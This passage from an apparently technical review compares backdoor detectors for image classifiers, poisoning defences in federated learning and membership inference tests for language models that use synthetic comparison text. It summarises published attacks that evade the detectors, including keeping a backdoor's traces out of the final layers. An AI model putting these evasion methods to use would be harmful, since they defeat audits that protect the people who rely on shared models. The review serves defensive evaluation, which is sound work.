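FreeEagle caught 98% of the CIFAR-10 models with patches, while the noise-based detector had caught none. Class-specific backdoors were harder to find, with detection rates from 70% to 89% across patches, blended images and filters. Neural Cleanse never caught more than a third of these, even though it had real images. FreeEagle has an advantage here because it examines every pair of source and target classes separately. FreeEagle's lowest rate was 62%, for a backdoor that had no added pattern and responded to sheep photographed in a meadow.

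As in the re-test, Fu and colleagues set a separate threshold for each setting. When they pooled all the models and used a single threshold, FreeEagle caught 65% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. They set thresholds using only the scores of clean models, so a tester wouldn't have to guess the attacker's trigger but would need dozens of clean models trained for the same task.

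Fu and colleagues expected FreeEagle to do better on tasks with more classes, because quartiles are more reliable when there are more values. Their own results fit this, but those of Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) in *BARBIE* don't. They ran FreeEagle on ResNet-50 models with patch backdoors, and it caught 99% of those trained on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) but none of those trained on TinyImageNet (200 classes).

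### MM-BD and BARBIE

Two other detectors also search for artificial probes, but they judge the results differently. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, wanted a test that needed neither real images nor other models. (Hang Wang led this team, which is separate from the teams behind Neural Cleanse and the noise-based detector.) MM-BD works on the whole network. For each class c, it starts from 30 images of random noise and adjusts their pixels to maximise the margin

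f_c(x) − max over k ≠ c of f_k(x)

This is the margin by which class c's logit exceeds the highest logit among the other classes, and MM-BD keeps the largest margin it finds. Wang and colleagues reason that real birds vary widely, while a trigger looks much the same in every poisoned training image. The model therefore overfits to the trigger during training, which makes an unusually large margin possible for the target class.

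To decide whether the largest margin is abnormal, MM-BD fits a bell-like curve for positive numbers, a gamma distribution, to the margins of all the other classes. It then calculates

p = 1 − H(r)^(K − 1)

where r is the largest margin, H(r) is the share of the curve that lies below it, and K is the number of classes. The model fails if p is less than 0.05. The exponent allows for the fact that the largest of many values tends to look extreme. With ten classes, a margin above 99% of the curve gives a p of about 0.09, and the model passes. A margin above 99.9% gives 0.009, and it fails.

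On CIFAR-10, MM-BD caught 91.3% of the backdoored models but also flagged 11.3% of the clean ones, more than twice the intended 5%, because nine margins are too few to fit a curve precisely. With a stricter cutoff of 0.005, it flagged no clean models and still caught 82.3% of the backdoored ones. The test can also mistake a clean model for a backdoored one if the model's training data contained far more examples of one class than of the others. And if an attacker makes every class a target, the test has no normal classes to fit the curve to.

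BARBIE returns to the inner layers. Like FreeEagle, it finds an artificial representation for each class, which Zhang and colleagues call the ordinary one. It also finds an "isolated" one, for which the search lowers the other classes' scores as well, because this should bring out whatever the backdoor has added. BARBIE then blends the isolated representation u of class b with the ordinary representation v of class k:

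(1 − β) · u + β · v

It measures the smallest β at which the classifier part switches its prediction to k. A value near 0.5 means the two classes are evenly matched. When Zhang and colleagues tested this on real and triggered images, the target class of an ordinary backdoor averaged 0.65, so it was hard to displace. The source class of a class-specific backdoor was easier to displace, at 0.32, while classes in a clean model averaged 0.44 and 0.52.

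BARBIE records the normal ranges of these values, and of several statistics based on them, in a set of clean models and flags any model that falls outside those ranges. With about 60 clean reference models per dataset and no backdoored ones, it caught between 84% and 100% of the backdoored models on four datasets, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues kept the false positive rates this low by widening the ranges by an amount they chose for each dataset. Without the widening, BARBIE flagged between 16% and 22% of the clean models.

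### HTell: random vectors and a linear formula

HTell uses random vectors instead of a search. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) feed these vectors into the head, the last block of a classifier, and check which class the outputs favour.

The reason for expecting them to favour a backdoor's target is easiest to see in a head with a single linear layer. Such a head gives class i the logit

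zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where h is the representation that reaches the head, wᵢ is a list of weights and bᵢ is a constant called the bias. Suppose the backdoor turns stop signs (class j) into speed limits (class t), and the trigger changes the representation of a stop sign from h to h + δ. For the attack to succeed by a margin of Δ, the model needs

(w_t − w_j) · h + (b_t − b_j) + (w_t − w_j) · δ > Δ

The first two terms describe the stop sign without its trigger. The model has to classify that image correctly, and if it does so by the same margin, these terms add up to −Δ or less. The last term, the trigger's contribution, must then be greater than 2Δ. Wang and colleagues derived the same doubling for a simple linear model to support MM-BD.

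Yu and colleagues expect δ to point in a direction mostly unrelated to ordinary image features, so w_t · δ should start near zero and training has to increase it. Training can do this by making the weights in w_t larger or by changing only some of them. It can also raise the bias b_t, which raises the target class's score on every input.

These changes also affect inputs without a trigger. If every entry of a random probe lies between 0 and 1, it averages ½, so the target's average lead over class j is

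½ · (sum of the weights in w_t − sum of the weights in w_j) + b_t − b_j

Suppose the head takes 512 numbers and the backdoor has made each of the target's weights 0.01 larger than those of the other classes. A probe at the average then gives the target a lead of 2.56. If the model's ten classes are otherwise tied, the target's probability is about 59% rather than 10%. If the probes are instead centred on zero, the lead averages zero, but the target's larger weights still make its logit vary more, so some probes will strongly favour it.

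The formula makes a distorted head likely, but it doesn't prove that every backdoor has one, because the inequality restricts only the sum of its terms.

HTell averages each class's probability over all the probes and flags the model if the highest average exceeds a threshold. For one group of classifiers, the thresholds were 0.179 with ten classes and 0.081 with 43, compared with 0.1 and 0.023 if the probability were split evenly among the classes.

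The probes don't have to look like anything, but their values must fall in the range that the head normally receives. HTell estimates this range by passing 32 images of random noise through the earlier layers. If the resulting values are never negative, it draws probes uniformly between 0 and 1. If they have both signs, it normally draws them from a bell curve centred on zero. The wrong choice does real damage:

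| Architecture | Uniform probes | Bell-curve probes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 99.1% / 1.1% | 81.3% / 8.2% |
| VGG-16 | 98.7% / 0% | 75.0% / 12.5% |
| EfficientNet | 62.5% / 10.0% | 96.8% / 0% |
| PreactResNet-18 | 57.1% / 9.1% | 98.1% / 1.1% |

Each cell gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate. It still matters whether the synthetic data is representative, but here that depends on the range and sign of a layer's values.

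### HTell's benchmark

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 6,000 backdoored models and over 700 clean ones, covering four datasets, 14 architectures and 21 kinds of attack. The main test used 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean models that were not used for calibration. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones, taking an average of 12.69 milliseconds per model.

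The false positive rate is based on only nine wrongly flagged clean models, so the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 4%. At 2.11%, a site with 10,000 mostly clean models would wrongly flag about 210 of them. But because the test is fast, it could serve as a first screen, with slower methods used only on the models it flags.

The standard version looks for one favoured class, so it doesn't suit attacks that produce no single favoured class. For these, Yu and colleagues compared the suspect model's whole pattern of responses with the average pattern of clean models. When every class was a target, this variant detected 693 of 700 backdoored models and flagged 8 of 210 clean ones. Against clean-label attacks, it detected 86 of 88 backdoored models but flagged 3 of 30 clean ones.

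HTell needs only the head's outputs, not its gradients or weights. But it isn't suitable for an ordinary online service, because customers can submit images but can't insert vectors just before the last block.

### Clean models in place of clean data

HTell uses no real images during a scan, but before the first scan, Yu and colleagues trained 85 clean and 485 backdoored models to choose the type of probe, the statistic and the threshold for each architecture. The 12.69 milliseconds don't include this work. Training those models also takes data for the task, which the tester is assumed not to have. The maintainer of a model-sharing site might already have trusted models for popular tasks, as Zhang and colleagues suggest. A hospital with a single classifier for a rare disease probably has none, and couldn't train any without images of that disease.

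The reference models then have to be representative, much as proxy images do in other tests. Yu and colleagues ran earlier detectors on 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models from their benchmark, after resetting the thresholds for each combination of dataset and architecture:

| Detector | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeEagle | 35.0% | 12.5% | 9 minutes |
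| MM-BD | 35.1% | 19.4% | 7 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 102 minutes |
| HTell | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12 milliseconds |

BARBIE's detection rate held up, but its false positive rate rose from under 4% to 59%. Yu and colleagues suspect that their clean models, which they trained from scratch with different random starting points, varied more than BARBIE's ranges allowed for. If so, the failure had little to do with BARBIE's artificial representations and happened because the reference models covered too little of the variation among clean models.

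The comparison probably exaggerates HTell's lead over FreeEagle and MM-BD. A detection by either of those two counted only if it identified the correct target class, while BARBIE only had to flag the model. MM-BD's rates in the table amount to an accuracy of about 58% on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, well below the 75.6% that Mirzaei and colleagues measured for it on BackdoorBench. HTell also benefited from calibration models that came from the same team as the test models and were trained in much the same way. A model uploaded by a stranger could differ from those calibration models in ways nobody has measured.

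Some evidence suggests that HTell's settings carry over to similar networks. Yu and colleagues used the settings from the main test on ResNet-20 and VGG-11 models, neither of which is among the benchmark's 14 architectures. HTell caught 43 of 44 backdoored models and flagged 2 of 44 clean ones, but the tasks were again CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that calibration is difficult for new architectures and that detection across open-ended combinations of architecture and dataset remains hard. They also found visible differences between clean and backdoored object detectors, and between clean and backdoored models trained to choose actions, but give no detection rates for either.

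A tester with many models for the same task may not need trusted ones. Yu and colleagues mixed clean and backdoored models and used HTell only to rank them by suspicion. The average precision, which is 100% when every backdoored model ranks above every clean one, was between 91% and 100% on CIFAR-10 and at least 99.5% on traffic signs. BARBIE also worked when 5% of its supposedly clean reference models were backdoored, with false positive rates of at most 7% on models from the BARBIE paper. Ranking can't help a tester who has only one model, though.

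### Whether backdoors always distort the last layers

These tests also depend on the backdoor leaving a mark in the part of the network that they examine. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents DFBScanner, a detector that looks for that mark directly. It uses no probes and reads only the weights and biases of the final layer. Yinbo Yu led both the DFBScanner and HTell teams.

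The DFBScanner paper reports that the mark a backdoor leaves varies from model to model. Some backdoors raised the average weight of the target class. In a ResNet-18 with a blended-image trigger, the target class's average weight looked normal, but its bias was the highest of any class. In other models, only the shape of the weight distribution changed. An earlier detector that checked only the average weight caught 64% of the backdoored models in the paper's comparison and flagged 11% of the clean ones. DFBScanner selects from 62 measures for each architecture and dataset. In the full benchmark, it caught 97.2% of 4,320 backdoored models and flagged 4.2% of 382 clean ones.

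DFBScanner's detection rate varied widely with the architecture. On CIFAR-10, it caught every backdoored ResNet-18 but only 80% of the VGG-16 models and 66% of the models using a small network called CNN6. Yu and colleagues attribute the lower rates to networks that end in several fully connected layers, because the distortion can spread across those layers and show less in the last one. They also found that the fixed thresholds of earlier detectors, including MM-BD and Neural Cleanse, were no longer the best when the architecture or dataset changed.

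The calibration models didn't need to cover every attack. When DFBScanner's calibration set included only a random half of the attack types, its detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell only slightly, from 91% to 88%. For these detectors, a close match in architecture and task seems to matter more than including the attacker's method in calibration.

### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who knows that testers will examine the last layers can try to keep traces of the backdoor out of them. One such attack cut HTell's detection rate to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. It lowered the models' ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point and didn't weaken the backdoor. DFBScanner's rates fell to 11.7% and 2.5% under a similar attack. MM-BD failed to flag a modified model whose trigger still worked on 96% of inputs.

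Moving HTell's probes to an earlier block restored its detection rate to 92% on CIFAR-10 and 89% on traffic signs. Yu and colleagues don't report how many clean models the moved probes would flag, so it isn't clear how useful this recovery would be to a tester.

FreeEagle's results suggest that detection is harder to evade when the network is cut at an earlier layer. The most effective attack against FreeEagle reduced its detection rate to 44% on traffic signs, but the backdoor then worked on only about 5% of inputs. A different attack left the backdoor usable but lowered the detection rate only from 99% to 93%. BARBIE, which also cuts the network near the middle, caught almost every model from two attacks that Zhang and colleagues designed against it. That result is less reassuring because BARBIE had a high false positive rate on other clean models, and a detector that flags most models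 will also catch most adaptive attacks.

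## Federated learning: checking client models without client data

In federated learning, many clients, such as phones, banks or hospitals, train one model together without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends them the current model, and each client trains it further on its own data. The clients return only the resulting changes to the weights, known as updates, which the server combines into a new global model. Google trains next-word prediction for its Android keyboard, Gboard, this way.

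The server can inspect every number in an update but can't see the client's data. A malicious client can label its pictures of cars as lorries, add a backdoor trigger to some of them, or send numbers that didn't come from training at all. The standard rule, federated averaging, takes the mean of the updates, weighted by how much data each client has. One client can therefore pull the model in any direction by sending a large enough update.

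Some defences need no checking data because they only compare the clients' updates with each other. One of these, Krum, keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) found that an attack designed for Krum raised the error rate of a digit classifier from 10% to 91%, and concluded that the server needs some trustworthy data of its own.

### FLTrust: judging updates with 100 clean examples

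In FLTrust, the server collects a small set of clean examples called the root dataset. For Gboard, Google has its employees type on the keyboard to produce one. In each round, the server trains the current model on the root data, just as a client would, and obtains its own update g₀. It then gives each client's update gᵢ a trust score:

TSᵢ = max(0, cᵢ), where cᵢ = (gᵢ · g₀) ÷ (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖)

The cosine cᵢ is negative if the client's update pulls against the server's, and such a client gets no trust at all. The server also rescales every update to the length of its own, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge one. The global update is the weighted average

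g = Σ TSᵢ · (‖g₀‖ ÷ ‖gᵢ‖) · gᵢ ÷ Σ TSᵢ

In an invented example, two clients train a model with two weights. The honest client sends the update (4, 3) and the attacker sends (−60, 80). Plain averaging gives (−28, 41.5), which comes almost entirely from the attacker's update. The table shows how FLTrust handles the same two updates when the root data are representative and when they aren't.

| | Representative root data | Unrepresentative root data |
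|---|---|---|
| Server's own update | (3, 4) | (−4, 3) |
| Honest client's trust score | 0.96 | 0 |
| Attacker's trust score | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Global update | (2.4, 3.2) | (−3, 4) |

In the first column, the honest client's cosine is (4·3 + 3·4) ÷ (5·5) = 0.96. The attacker's update is scaled down from length 100 to length 5 and gets less than a third as much weight as the honest client's. In the second column, the server's update points in a different direction, so the honest client has no influence and the attacker determines the direction.

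Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets, usually with 20% of the clients malicious and 100 root examples from the same distribution as the clients' data. Under attacks meant to lower accuracy, FLTrust's error rate was at most four percentage points higher than federated averaging's with no attack. In a backdoor attack, malicious clients multiplied their updates by the total number of clients. The attack worked on at most 3% of triggered inputs under FLTrust, compared with up to 100% under federated averaging.

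The FLTrust paper varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples on handwritten digits and found that 100 were enough. A model trained on the root examples alone had an error rate of 21%, against about 5% for FLTrust. A dataset too small to train a good model can therefore still be large enough to check the clients' training.

### When the root data lean towards one class

Cao and colleagues then filled more and more of the root dataset with examples of a single class. The table shows the highest error rate, in per cent, under four attacks on accuracy, and the last column shows the error rate without an attack.

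| Task | No bias | 40% one class | 60% one class | 80% one class | 80%, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, spread evenly among clients | 4 | 8 | 89 | 90 | 5 |
| Digits, spread unevenly | 6 | 8 | 13 | 90 | 11 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 14 | 16 | 90 | 90 | 16 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 20 | 27 | 68 | 90 | 90 |
| Activity from phone sensors | 5 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 7 |
| Bowel-cancer tissue | 13 | 14 | 89 | 89 | 13 |

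With ten classes, guessing gives an error rate of 90%. Protection held on every task when 40% of the root data came from one class. It failed on four of the six tasks at 60% and on all of them at 80%.

The last column should worry anyone who runs such a server. With evenly spread digits and an 80% bias, the model's error rate was 5% without an attack and 90% under the worst one. An operator who saw only the 5% could not have known that the protection was gone. On CIFAR-10, the same bias ruined the model even when every client was honest.

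The bias had much less effect on the backdoor attack, which succeeded on at most 6% of inputs even when 60% of the root data came from one class. This is probably because the attack relies on very large updates, which the server shrinks regardless of what its root data contain.

These experiments don't separate the effect of class imbalance from the effect of having few examples. When 60 of 100 examples come from one class, each of the other nine has only four or five. A larger root dataset with the same imbalance might have worked better, but Cao and colleagues don't report testing this. They also prove a limit on how far any number of attackers can push the model from its best state, but the proof assumes that the root data and every client's data come from the same distribution. The server can't check this directly because it can't see the clients' data.

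### A public dataset and an auditor model

A server that can't collect root data may be able to use a public dataset instead. *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications* (Raza, Li and colleagues, 2022) tests this approach on heartbeat recordings and human activity data. The server trains a reference model on public data and records its last convolutional layer's response to each example. It then trains a second model, the auditor, to recognise normal responses. To check a client, the server loads the client's weights into the reference model, runs the public test examples through it and measures the share of responses that the auditor classifies as abnormal.

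In the heartbeat experiment, the server rejected any client with more than 25% abnormal responses. The attackers scored between 48% and 100%, and the honest clients scored up to 22%. The cutoff separated the two groups, but there were only three clients, one of them malicious. Each honest client differed from the others mainly in having 40% to 50% fewer examples of one class. The public data also apparently came from the same collections as the clients' data, so the experiment didn't test a real mismatch. An honest hospital with more unusual patients would have been rejected if it scored more than three percentage points above the highest honest score.

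Raza and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't work for rare diseases, fast-changing viruses or tasks in which new classes keep appearing. The method leaves out anyone whose condition is missing from the public collection. The data used for checking don't expose any client's records, but the server still handles each client's individual update, and attackers can sometimes reconstruct training examples from those updates.

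Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, object to trusting one party with the auditor, so they have each client train a candidate auditor and the clients vote on which to use. *FIDELIS* also warns that the public data used for checking in an earlier system may be unrepresentative or poisoned. However, all clients in *FIDELIS* train and test the candidates on the same public dataset, so a vote can reject a bad auditor but can't make up for kinds of data missing from that dataset.

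### Checking data generated at the server

*PDGAN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed generating the checking data with a GAN. According to the survey *Federated Learning* (2024), PDGAN rebuilds samples from the parameters in the clients' updates, and the server drops any client whose accuracy on these samples falls below a threshold. But the better the samples match the clients' data, the more the server learns about records that federated learning is supposed to keep private.

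Later methods have mostly learned from the combined, or global, model, which should reveal less about any one client. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Using Generative Adversarial Networks* (2025) criticises the earlier GAN defence for needing auxiliary data and trains its generator from the global model alone. SafeFL, the method in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), saves the global models from the first rounds and uses them to make synthetic examples that should train a network about as well as all the clients' real data would.

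Both methods are somewhat circular, because if attackers took part in the early rounds, their influence is already in the models that produce the checking data. The checking data may also lack a class that only a few clients have, because the global model has learned little about it. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) compared several defences with its own and found SafeFL the weakest and most variable. SafeFL's detection rate fell below 0.7 on most attacks when few clients were malicious.

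*FedFG* (2026) generates inner representations instead of images, much as FreeEagle does. The server merges the clients' generators, uses the merged generator to produce examples of every class equally often, and measures how well each client's classifier labels them. It also compares the clients' predictions and uses the median absolute deviation to find outliers. A rare class gets as many probes as a common one, although its probes may still lack variety. Malicious clients can also influence the merged generator. FedFG gives less weight to clients that scored badly in earlier rounds, but it has no earlier scores to use in the first round.

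A server that has a few real records can use them to generate synthetic ones. *GuardFed* (2025) does this for tabular data with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model of how the values in each column vary and how the columns vary together. The copula can generate any number of records, but a group that is absent from the real sample will probably be absent from the synthetic one too. In FreD's repairs, adding one real image per class to the synthetic images helped only a little, but that finding may not apply when the sample misses a whole group.

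*Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning* (2026) gives an example of such a gap. Its clients had handwritten letters, and many classes included both capital and small forms, but the server's synthetic letters had only one form per class. An honest client with mostly small letters could therefore do badly on a server test made only of capitals. Coverage can also get worse over time. *On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) points out that the data distribution drifts over training rounds, so a GAN that supplies checking data needs continual retraining.

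### Clients as validators

The clients have the real data, so the server can ask them to check each other's models. But a malicious client can lie about its results, and it can try to reconstruct another client's training data from the model it receives. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023) tried to solve both problems together in *FLShield*.

FLShield never sends out a single client's model. In one version, the server builds a blended model for each client, with 25% from that client's update and 75% from others that point in a similar direction. In the other version, it groups similar updates and averages each group. Each validator then measures, for every class i,

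average loss of the previous global model − average loss of the blended model

on its own examples of that class. A positive value means that the blended model has improved on the class. The server discards validation reports that look like outliers, averages the rest and judges each blended model by its worst class. It keeps the better half of the blended models and averages the individual updates behind them.

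Using the worst class helps with narrow attacks. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, 40% of the clients labelled cars as lorries. The final model recognised 51% of cars with no defence, 57% with FLTrust, and 81% or 84% with FLShield, depending on the version. Removing exactly the malicious updates would have given 84%. A few flipped labels don't change an update's overall direction much, which may be why FLTrust did little better than no defence.

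Separate scores for each class also make validators with different data easier to compare. Kabir and colleagues drew half of each client's examples from one class and the rest from the others. Reports from validators with different main classes were only slightly further apart (0.0128) than reports from validators with the same main class (0.0126). But these validators had examples of every class. When a validator has too few examples of a class, it leaves that score blank and the server fills in an estimate. If almost no validators have enough examples of a class, its score will rest mostly on estimates.

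The blended models seem to protect privacy fairly well. Kabir and colleagues ran a reconstruction attack on them and got only unrecognisable images, even when they gave the attacker extra information. *FedReview* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler design that exposes more, because randomly chosen clients receive other clients' individual updates. These reviewers rank the updates by their loss on local data and vote on which to remove. When clients have different mixtures of classes, the reviewers use class-balanced samples so that a common class doesn't dominate the ranking.

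### Honest clients with unusual data

All these tests check whether a client's update fits some reference, whether that is the server's root data, a public dataset, synthetic examples or the other clients. An update may fit poorly because the client is malicious or because it has data nobody else has. If one hospital treats most of the patients with a rare disease, its update will change the model in ways that no other hospital's does, which can look like an attack. *GShield* (2025) notes that natural differences between clients' data make honest updates vary widely, and Kabir and colleagues observe that honest updates can even look more divergent than malicious ones.

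Some attackers choose updates that fall within the normal spread of honest ones. Honest clients with unusual data can't adjust their updates this way, so a stricter threshold may remove more of them without catching those attackers.

Few of these papers report how often their methods wrongly flag honest clients, and fewer say which ones. *SMTFL* (2025) reports that its method identified over 97.3% of malicious clients across different data distributions, but wrongly flagged more honest clients when the distribution was highly imbalanced.

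FLShield caught every malicious update in the car-and-lorry experiment but also rejected 9% of the honest updates in one version and 13% in the other. Kabir and colleagues don't break these rejections down by the clients' data. They say FLShield also filters out updates that don't generalise well, and they credit this for the cases where it beat perfect removal of the attackers. But the gain is in average accuracy, and the people whose data were left out may not share it. With one blended model per client, the rule of keeping the better half would also reject half the clients even if there were no attackers.

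*FedCAP* (2024) reports a false positive rate of zero in most cases, but it missed every malicious client on two datasets when tested against an attack that makes only small changes. Average accuracy on those datasets still fell by less than 1%, because FedCAP builds a customised model for each client and largely keeps malicious updates out of the honest clients' models. This reduces the need to identify malicious clients, but it doesn't produce a single model for everyone.

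Excluding honest updates can make a model much less accurate, even without an attack. In Cao and colleagues' experiments with CIFAR-10, federated averaging had an error rate of 16% when all clients were honest, while Krum, which keeps one update and ignores the rest, had one of 54%.

Average error can also hide a loss that falls on rare cases. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) examined systems that learn to recognise cyberattacks, including some that few clients ever see. Detection of these rare attacks dropped sharply as the share of malicious clients rose from 20% to 40%. The paper's interpretation, based on one set of configurations, is that the noise added for privacy may scatter honest updates about rare attacks, and the defence may then weaken those updates because they look atypical. Some of the loss may also have come directly from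 the malicious clients.

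## Synthetic comparison data for testing whether a text was in the training set

A publisher may want to know whether a developer trained a language model on its books, which backdoor detectors can't determine. Membership inference tests whether one record, such as a paragraph or a patient's file, was in the training data. Dataset inference tests whether a whole collection was, such as everything one author has written.

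Testing whether a text was in the training set relies on models usually doing better on their training examples than on new ones. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. Its loss on a text is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens. Predictable text has a low loss, and training on a text lowers its loss. But a standard legal clause has a low loss even if the model was never trained on that particular contract. The tester therefore needs comparison texts that are equally predictable and that the developer definitely didn't use for training. Synthetic texts can serve this purpose, but only if the model predicts them as well as it predicts human writing it wasn't trained on.

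### The first measurements, on shopping records

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, measured how much worse this kind of test performs with synthetic data than with real data. Their main target was a classifier that Google's prediction service had trained on 10,000 shoppers' records. Each record had 600 yes-or-no entries, one for each product the shopper might have bought.

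They first trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, choosing the training records themselves so that they knew which records each model had seen. They then trained a classifier, the attack model, to tell a shadow model's outputs on its own training records from its outputs on other records. Finally, they applied the attack model to the target's outputs.

The shadow models need training data similar to the target's, and Shokri and colleagues compared three sources. The first was real records from the same population. The second was random records that matched how often shoppers bought each product, but not which products they bought together. They generated the third by querying the target. Starting from a random record, they changed some entries, kept the change if the target's confidence in a chosen class didn't fall, and repeated this until the confidence was high enough. Each finished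 record took 156 queries on average.

| Data for the shadow models | Precision | Recall | Non-members wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 93.5% | 99.4% | about 7% |
| Synthesised by querying the target | 89.6% | 52.6% | about 6% |
| Drawn from product frequencies | 79.5% | 99.1% | about 26% |

Precision is the share of flagged records that really were in the training set, and recall is another name for the true positive rate. The last column follows from the other two because the test used equal numbers of members and non-members. With frequency-based records, the attack found nearly every member but falsely flagged about a quarter of the non-members. With query-based records, which were synthesised from the target, it falsely flagged few non-members but missed almost half the members. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since the frequency-based test used 187,300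 records and 20 shadow models, while the query-based test used 30,000 records and eight shadow models.

The query-based records also covered a few classes poorly, and precision for those classes fell below 10%. Each made up less than 0.6% of the target's training data, and some had fewer than 30 records. The target had learned too little about these classes for the search to find good examples.

Slightly inaccurate real data did less harm. In a test on location records, precision was 67.8% with real data, 66.6% after Shokri and colleagues randomised 10% of the entries, and 61.3% after they randomised 20%.

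### From single texts to whole collections

The shopping classifier was an easy target because it had memorised so much. It classified 99.9% of its training records correctly but only 66% of new ones. Large language models are harder to test. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) suggests that this is because a model that sees each text once among a huge number of others may retain little trace of it, and because unseen texts share many phrases with the training data.

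In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) pooled weak signals of membership from many texts. An author supplies the suspect texts and some unpublished ones of the same kind, such as drafts. The tester splits both sets in half, computes several membership scores, including the loss, on the first halves, and fits a linear formula that combines the scores to separate suspect from unpublished texts. The tester then applies the formula to the second halves and uses a t-test to check whether the suspect texts score higher for membership than chance would explain. The test needs the model's token probabilities, which an online service may not show, so Maini and colleagues assume a trusted third party can get them.

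The method was tested on Pythia, a family of open language models trained on a public collection called the Pile. Part of the Pile was held out from training, so it is known which texts the models were trained on. The method distinguished training text from held-out text in every subset of the Pile, with p-values below 0.1, and needed only 1,000 texts. When both sets of texts came from the held-out portion, the p-values were always above 0.5.

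### Dates and topics mistaken for training

A t-test detects any difference between two sets of texts, whether or not training caused it. WikiMIA, a popular collection for evaluating membership inference, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onward as non-members. One attack had an AUROC of about 0.7 on it. Maini and colleagues replaced the older articles with Wikipedia text from the Pile's held-out portion, so that neither set had been in the training data. The AUROC was still 0.7, but it was close to 0.5 on Wikipedia text from a single period.

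In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built classifiers that never queried a model. These beat the best published attacks on all eight collections tested. On WikiMIA, a classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%, compared with 43.2% for the best attack. Even a one-month gap produced detectable differences. Research papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain "GPT-4" or a formatting tag for a conference with a March deadline. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, also found strong differences between members and non-members in every collection it analysed that researchers had assembled after a model's training.

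Text by the same author isn't necessarily a good match either. For *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Bihe Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025; a different team from the one behind PDGAN) collected and shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger. They fine-tuned a Pythia model on 450 of the posts, then ran dataset inference on posts left out of training, using other left-out posts for comparison. The test gave a false positive in all five settings, with p-values of 0.002 or less, even though in one setting a text classifier could barely distinguish the two sets (AUROC of 0.52). Differences in topic and vocabulary between posts were apparently enough to cause the error. Zhao and colleagues warn that an author could exploit this by supplying mismatched comparison texts.

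### When synthetic origin looks like training

Synthetic comparison texts can cause the same error. In an invented example, a model's average loss is 3.0 on human writing it hasn't seen and 2.9 on human writing it was trained on. The developer trained it on author A's books but not author B's. For each author, the gap is the loss on the comparison texts minus the loss on the author's texts, and a positive gap suggests that the model was trained on the author's texts.

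| Comparison texts | Their loss | Gap for A | Gap for B | Apparently trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, unseen | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0 | A |
| Synthetic, less predictable | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A and B |
| Synthetic, more predictable | 2.7 | −0.2 | −0.3 | Neither |

If the synthetic text is less predictable to the model than human writing, any human author's text will seem to have been in the training set, whether or not it was. Collecting more text makes this wrong result look more certain. For example, if losses vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, a false gap of 0.2 in average loss is about nine standard errors with 1,000 texts on each side.

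Generated text is usually more predictable than human writing, because generators favour likely words. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (Naseh and Mireshghallah, 2025) tested attacks on GPT-Neo, another model trained on public data. It kept the human-written texts from the training set but replaced the human-written texts from outside it with continuations by Llama 3.1. The AUROC of a simple loss-based attack fell from 0.66 to 0.20, so the attack ranked a synthetic text as more likely to be training data than a real training text in about 80% of pairs. With continuations by GPT-3.5, the AUROC was 0.39.

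The direction of the error also depends on the score. One attack divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size, to allow for repetitive writing. On Wikipedia text, its AUROC rose from 0.62 with human non-members to 0.96 with continuations by Llama 2. The members were the same in both tests, so the extra 0.34 must have come from the synthetic text. A tester relying on this score could easily make the false accusation in the table's middle row, even though Naseh and Mireshghallah consider this attack more robust than the others.

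### Completing the author's own sentences

Zhao and colleagues tried to make synthetic text that matches an author's writing closely enough for dataset inference. They cut the suspect documents into snippets of 32 or 64 tokens, shuffled them and set about 2,000 aside. They fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on the rest, then split each reserved snippet in two and had the model complete the first part. They used the real endings as the suspect set and the generated endings as the comparison set.

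One patent snippet describes a portable device for carrying sports equipment. The real ending mentions hockey sticks, while the generated one mentions "multiple pairs of basketballs". Both endings continue the same text mid-sentence, so they should differ less than two unrelated passages would.

To check the match, Zhao and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell real text from generated text. It had an AUROC of 0.99 on paraphrases by GPT-4, which overused words such as "remarkable" and "moreover". On the completed endings, its AUROC was only 0.52.

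### Separating membership from synthetic origin

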